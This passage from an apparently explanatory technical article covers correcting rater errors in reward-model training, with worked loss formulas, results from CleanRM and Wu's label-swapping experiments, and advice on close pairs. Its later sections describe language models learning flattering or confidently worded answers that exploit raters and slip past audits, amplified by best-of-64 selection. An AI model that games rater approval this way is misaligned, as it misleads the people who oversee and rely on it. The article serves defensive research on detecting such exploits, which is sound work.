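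With this method, a developer can see which features made a pair suspicious, something a count of shifts does not reveal. But Shi and colleagues already knew they were looking for unsafe answers. Someone searching for unknown exploits would not know which of the 16,384 features to keep.

Of these projects, only *Skywork-Reward-V2* collected new human judgments for training. Yeh and Li used models and automatic rules to find suspect pairs, while Shi and colleagues used a reward model's features and GPT-4o's ratings of those features. None of the projects showed raters the same pair twice and used changes in their judgments to decide which pairs to drop. Dropping suspect pairs can improve training, but it is unknown whether such changes would identify the right pairs to drop.

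### Correcting the loss for a known error rate

A developer with only a pool estimate can still correct the training formula. Let e be the probability that a recorded verdict is the reverse of the correct one. Training minimises a loss. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model assigns to the recorded verdict. It is written L(A) when the verdict favours A and L(B) when it favours B.

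The aim is to find a corrected loss, C, that on average equals the loss on the correct verdict. If A is correct, the data show A with probability 1 − e and B with probability e, so

(1 − e) × C(A) + e × C(B) = L(A).

If B is correct,

e × C(A) + (1 − e) × C(B) = L(B).

Multiplying the upper equation by 1 − e and the lower one by e, then subtracting, removes C(B). Since (1 − e)² − e² = 1 − 2e, the result is

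C(A) = [(1 − e) × L(A) − e × L(B)] / (1 − 2e).

For example, suppose the reward model gives A a probability of 80%, so that L(A) is 0.22 and L(B) is 1.61. With an error rate of 10%, the corrected loss is 0.05 if the verdict is A and 1.78 if it is B. If A is correct, the average corrected loss is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1.78 = 0.22, the same as L(A).

The correction undoes the blurring that random errors cause. If a share q of recorded verdicts favours A, a reward model trained on the corrected loss learns a preference of

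(q − e) / (1 − 2e).

With an error rate of 10%, a true preference of 90% appears in the data as 82%, and the formula turns 82% back into 90%. The correction increases random variation because it multiplies the effect of reversing one label on the loss by 1/(1 − 2e), where e is the error rate. This factor is 1.25 at an error rate of 10% and 5 at 40%.

If errors are independent, the shift rate is 2e(1 − e), where e is the error rate. An auditor can't determine e from the shift rate alone, because a rater who is nearly always wrong is as consistent as one who is nearly always right. A shift rate of 15.6%, for example, fits an error rate of either 8.5% or 91.5%.

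Even with the correct average error rate, the formula cannot fix errors that favour a particular feature. Suppose flattering answers and plain ones are equally good, but raters choose the flattering answer 65% of the time. With e set at 8.5%, the formula turns 65% into 68%, which makes the bias worse. It pushes every preference further from 50% and never moves one to the other side, so if a worse answer usually wins because it flatters, the formula still ranks it above the better one.

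Correcting such errors takes at least two rates. Let μ be the chance that raters reject a flattering answer that deserves to win, and ν the chance that they accept one that deserves to lose. The true preference is then

(q − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

If μ is 5% and ν is 35%, this turns the observed 65% into the correct 50%. To find these rates, the developer needs some flattering answers whose quality is already known.

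*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates both rates separately for each response. The method applies to approval or disapproval of single responses, such as likes, rather than to comparisons. It requires a small set of clean labels, which came from 5% of the training data in the main experiment. A network outputs two error rates for each response, and the formula gives the preference those rates imply. Training adjusts the rates until the implied preferences match the clean labels on similar responses.

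Pan and colleagues measured how well the resulting reward models predicted clean test labels. In the table, 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means the model did no better than always predicting the average.

| Correction | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One error rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Separate rates for each response | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

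Using a single rate gave about half of the possible improvement on HelpSteer and a quarter on PKU-SafeRLHF. When Pan and colleagues used the better reward models to train the language model Qwen3-8B, it scored 0.794 on a safety benchmark, compared with 0.665 without any correction.

However, the researchers created the errors artificially, by flipping labels with probabilities that depended on another reward model's scores. Their method can handle this kind of variation well. No human rater judged anything a second time. Pan and colleagues also point out that noisy labels alone generally can't determine the error rates of individual responses. Asking the same raters again does not solve this, since they can repeat the same mistake. A developer who wants to correct the loss should therefore have experts judge a random sample of outputs, as well as measure how often ordinary raters change their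 verdicts.

### Adjusting features, rater weights and the task

Once an auditor has measured how much one feature affects the pool's choices, the developer can subtract that effect from the reward. Suppose raters see an answer with and without added praise and choose the flattering version 60% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, that 60% rate corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The developer can subtract 0.41 from the score of every flattering answer without knowing which raters the praise swayed.

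This adjustment removes only the average effect. Praise may sway raters more when a user describes a personal plan than when a user asks for a recipe, so the same deduction would be too small for answers about the plan and too large for answers about the recipe. The developer also needs a reliable way to recognise praise in new answers.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a way to find and suppress features inside a trained reward model. The researchers rewrote answers without changing their meaning, or added irrelevant text, until the model reversed its preference. In one example, they added a warning to the better answer that it might be harmful and a sentence to the worse answer calling it helpful and safe. They then used a sparse autoencoder to identify which features had become more active, and suppressed those features whenever the model scored an answer. According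 to the paper, this substantially reduced wrong preferences on tests of harmlessness and factual accuracy without retraining the model.

The method is in effect an invariance audit of the reward model, and it can find weaknesses that came from training rather than from the raters. It works only for changes that someone thinks to test. It also assumes that people would prefer the same answer before and after the change, so it doesn't help when the added text also sways people.

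A developer can also give more weight to consistent raters. If raters err independently, the best way to combine their verdicts on a pair with two possible answers is to weight each rater by ln((1 − e)/e), where e is that rater's error rate. A shift rate of 9.5% implies an error rate of 5% and a weight of 2.9. A shift rate of 32% implies an error rate of 20% and a weight of 1.4, so the more consistent rater counts about twice as much.

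The same rule gives the most weight to a rater who reliably falls for an exploit. A rater who chooses the flattering answer over a better one 95% of the time also has a shift rate of 9.5%. The developer would count that rater's mistakes twice as heavily as the judgments of a less consistent rater who resists flattery more often.

Filtering raters can change the data substantially. When Ghafouri and colleagues excluded the less consistent annotators in PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. They did not test whether a reward model trained on the new labels was better. Because the more consistent annotators also gave higher harm ratings, filtering may have replaced one group's standards with another's.

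Ghafouri and colleagues recommend different remedies for different causes of inconsistency. They suggest excluding or down-weighting responses that reflect no real preference, such as widely varying scores for a greeting. They recommend improving how the question is asked and interpreting the answers with caution if raters form a preference on the spot, and fixing the task or screening the annotators if the fault lies in the measurement.

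Changing the task can also turn a one-sided error into a random one. If raters tend to choose the second answer, the developer can randomise the order so that neither answer benefits on average. The remaining errors are closer to the random kind that a single error rate can correct. But flattery is part of the answer, so the developer cannot randomise it without writing new versions of the answer.

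The Skywork results support giving raters better tools to counter exploits that work because raters cannot check an answer. Wu's choice-blindness experiment showed that raters readily defend verdicts they never gave. Wu suggests asking raters to state their criteria before they choose, measuring their confidence, and arranging comparisons so that contradictory preferences become visible. Wu did not test whether these changes lead to better reward models.

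### What swapped labels do to a reward model

Wu also measured how wrong labels affect training, using HH-RLHF, a public dataset with 160,800 training comparisons. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs and trained reward models on the result. The models were DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion).

The reward signal, measured as the average score difference between preferred and rejected answers, halved for DeBERTa when 16.3% of labels were swapped and for Gemma when 32.6% were. Accuracy fell much less at first, by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the weaker signal.

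The Bradley–Terry formula predicts part of the reduction in reward signal. Randomly swapping labels pulls every preference towards 50%, which shrinks the score differences but leaves the better answer ahead. The noise-corrected loss can in principle restore those differences. A more worrying result is that, with 10% of labels swapped, the trained DeBERTa model reversed its preference on 11% of test pairs.

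Wu then swapped 30% of the labels selectively, choosing either the pairs with the largest score differences or those with the smallest.

| Labels swapped | Test pairs on which DeBERTa's preference changed |
|---|---|
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| 30%, clearest pairs | 23% |
| 30%, closest pairs | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

Reversing the labels on the closest pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while reversing them on the clearest pairs left it largely intact. Wu attributes this to close pairs contributing most to what a reward model learns. The loss formula alone does not explain the result, because reversing a label changes the gradient on a pair's score difference by the same amount whether the pair is close or clear. The cause must lie in the content of the pairs or in how Wu ranked them, and Wu does not say which model supplied the ranking.

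To see the effect on a model's answers, Wu generated 64 candidate answers to each of 200 prompts and selected the one each reward model scored highest. Wu then scored the selected answers with the reward model trained on the original labels. Answers selected with that same model scored 0.335 points higher than randomly selected ones. With half the labels swapped, the improvement disappeared, as expected, because such labels contain no information about quality and accuracy had also fallen to chance. The more useful finding is that every reward model's own scores for its selected answers kept rising as the number of candidates grew, even when the answers did not improve.

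### Whether to drop close pairs

Close pairs are also the ones that an audit tends to flag by mistake. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, explain why they can be valuable. They study which comparisons a developer should pay people to label. In a simple reward model with one feature, the information from one comparison is

p(1 − p) × d²,

where p is the probability that A wins and d is the difference between the two answers on that feature. The quantity p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when it is 90% and about 0.01 when it is 99%. For the same d, an even comparison is therefore worth nearly three times as much as one that A wins 90% of the time. Shen and colleagues compare an uninformative pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

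In the earlier example with 490 near-ties among the ordinary outputs, the sequential test flagged about 470 of them. If raters favour one answer 92% of the time on the other ordinary outputs, and d is the same for every pair, dropping those 470 pairs removes 4.8% of the ordinary data but 14.5% of the information in it. Flipping their labels is riskier, because if raters choose the better answer 60% of the time, only 40% of the flipped labels are correct. Flipping would also resemble Wu's swapping of the closest pairs, which did much more damage than swapping the same number at random.

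Some close pairs are not worth keeping. If two answers are nearly identical, d is close to zero and the reward model learns almost nothing from the comparison. Yeh and Li found that their committee was more likely than GPT-4o to remove pairs where both answers suggested harmful behaviour, and its cleaning usually led to better models. A comparison between two different but equally good recipes should be treated differently from one between two bad answers to a vague prompt.

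A developer can avoid the choice by keeping the fresh verdicts that the audit collected. If answer A wins six of ten new comparisons, the developer can replace the original label with the loss

0.6 × L(A) + 0.4 × L(B),

which is lowest when the reward model predicts a 60% chance for A. This treats a near-tie as a near-tie and discards nothing. It does not remove an exploit, because a flattering answer that wins six of ten comparisons would still receive credit for its flattery. An expert would have to judge the pair on its merits.

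### When training favours exploits that pass the audit

So far we have considered a fixed set of outputs, but a developer uses the reward model to train a language model that will produce new ones. Training reinforces whatever raises the reward model's score, including exploits that remain in the data.

If half of the 200 exploiting outputs in the invented audit are stable, a sequential search misses all of those and a tenth of the others, so 110 exploiting outputs remain after the developer drops the flagged verdicts. If the next model produces stable and unstable exploits in the same proportion as those 110, of which 100 are stable, the same audit will find only about 8% of its exploits. The developer would see a much shorter list of flags and might conclude that the problem had almost disappeared.

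Choosing the highest-scoring answer can make a rare exploit common. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a stable exploit that the reward model scores above any honest answer. If the developer generates 64 candidates for each prompt, as Wu did, and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one contains the exploit is 1 − 0.99^64. The chosen answer would therefore exploit raters on about 47% of prompts.

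Pool estimates can mislead a developer in the same way. If a fifth of the new model's winning outputs were stable exploits and the rest were ordinary, the pool's shift rate would fall from 15.6% to about 12%, which could look like an improvement. Deducting reward for flattery has a similar weakness, since the language model can learn to win approval with another feature that nobody has measured, such as confident language.

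The developer should therefore repeat the audit on outputs from each new model and remeasure the effects of features. Keeping some kinds of probe out of data cleaning also helps. If the developer cleans the data using reordering and repetition but reserves paraphrases for testing, training is less likely to select for exploits that survive paraphrasing.

Reserved probes will not reveal exploits that work under every change of presentation. To find those exploits, the developer needs some tasks whose answers it can check but raters cannot easily check, as Wen and colleagues had in their experiments.
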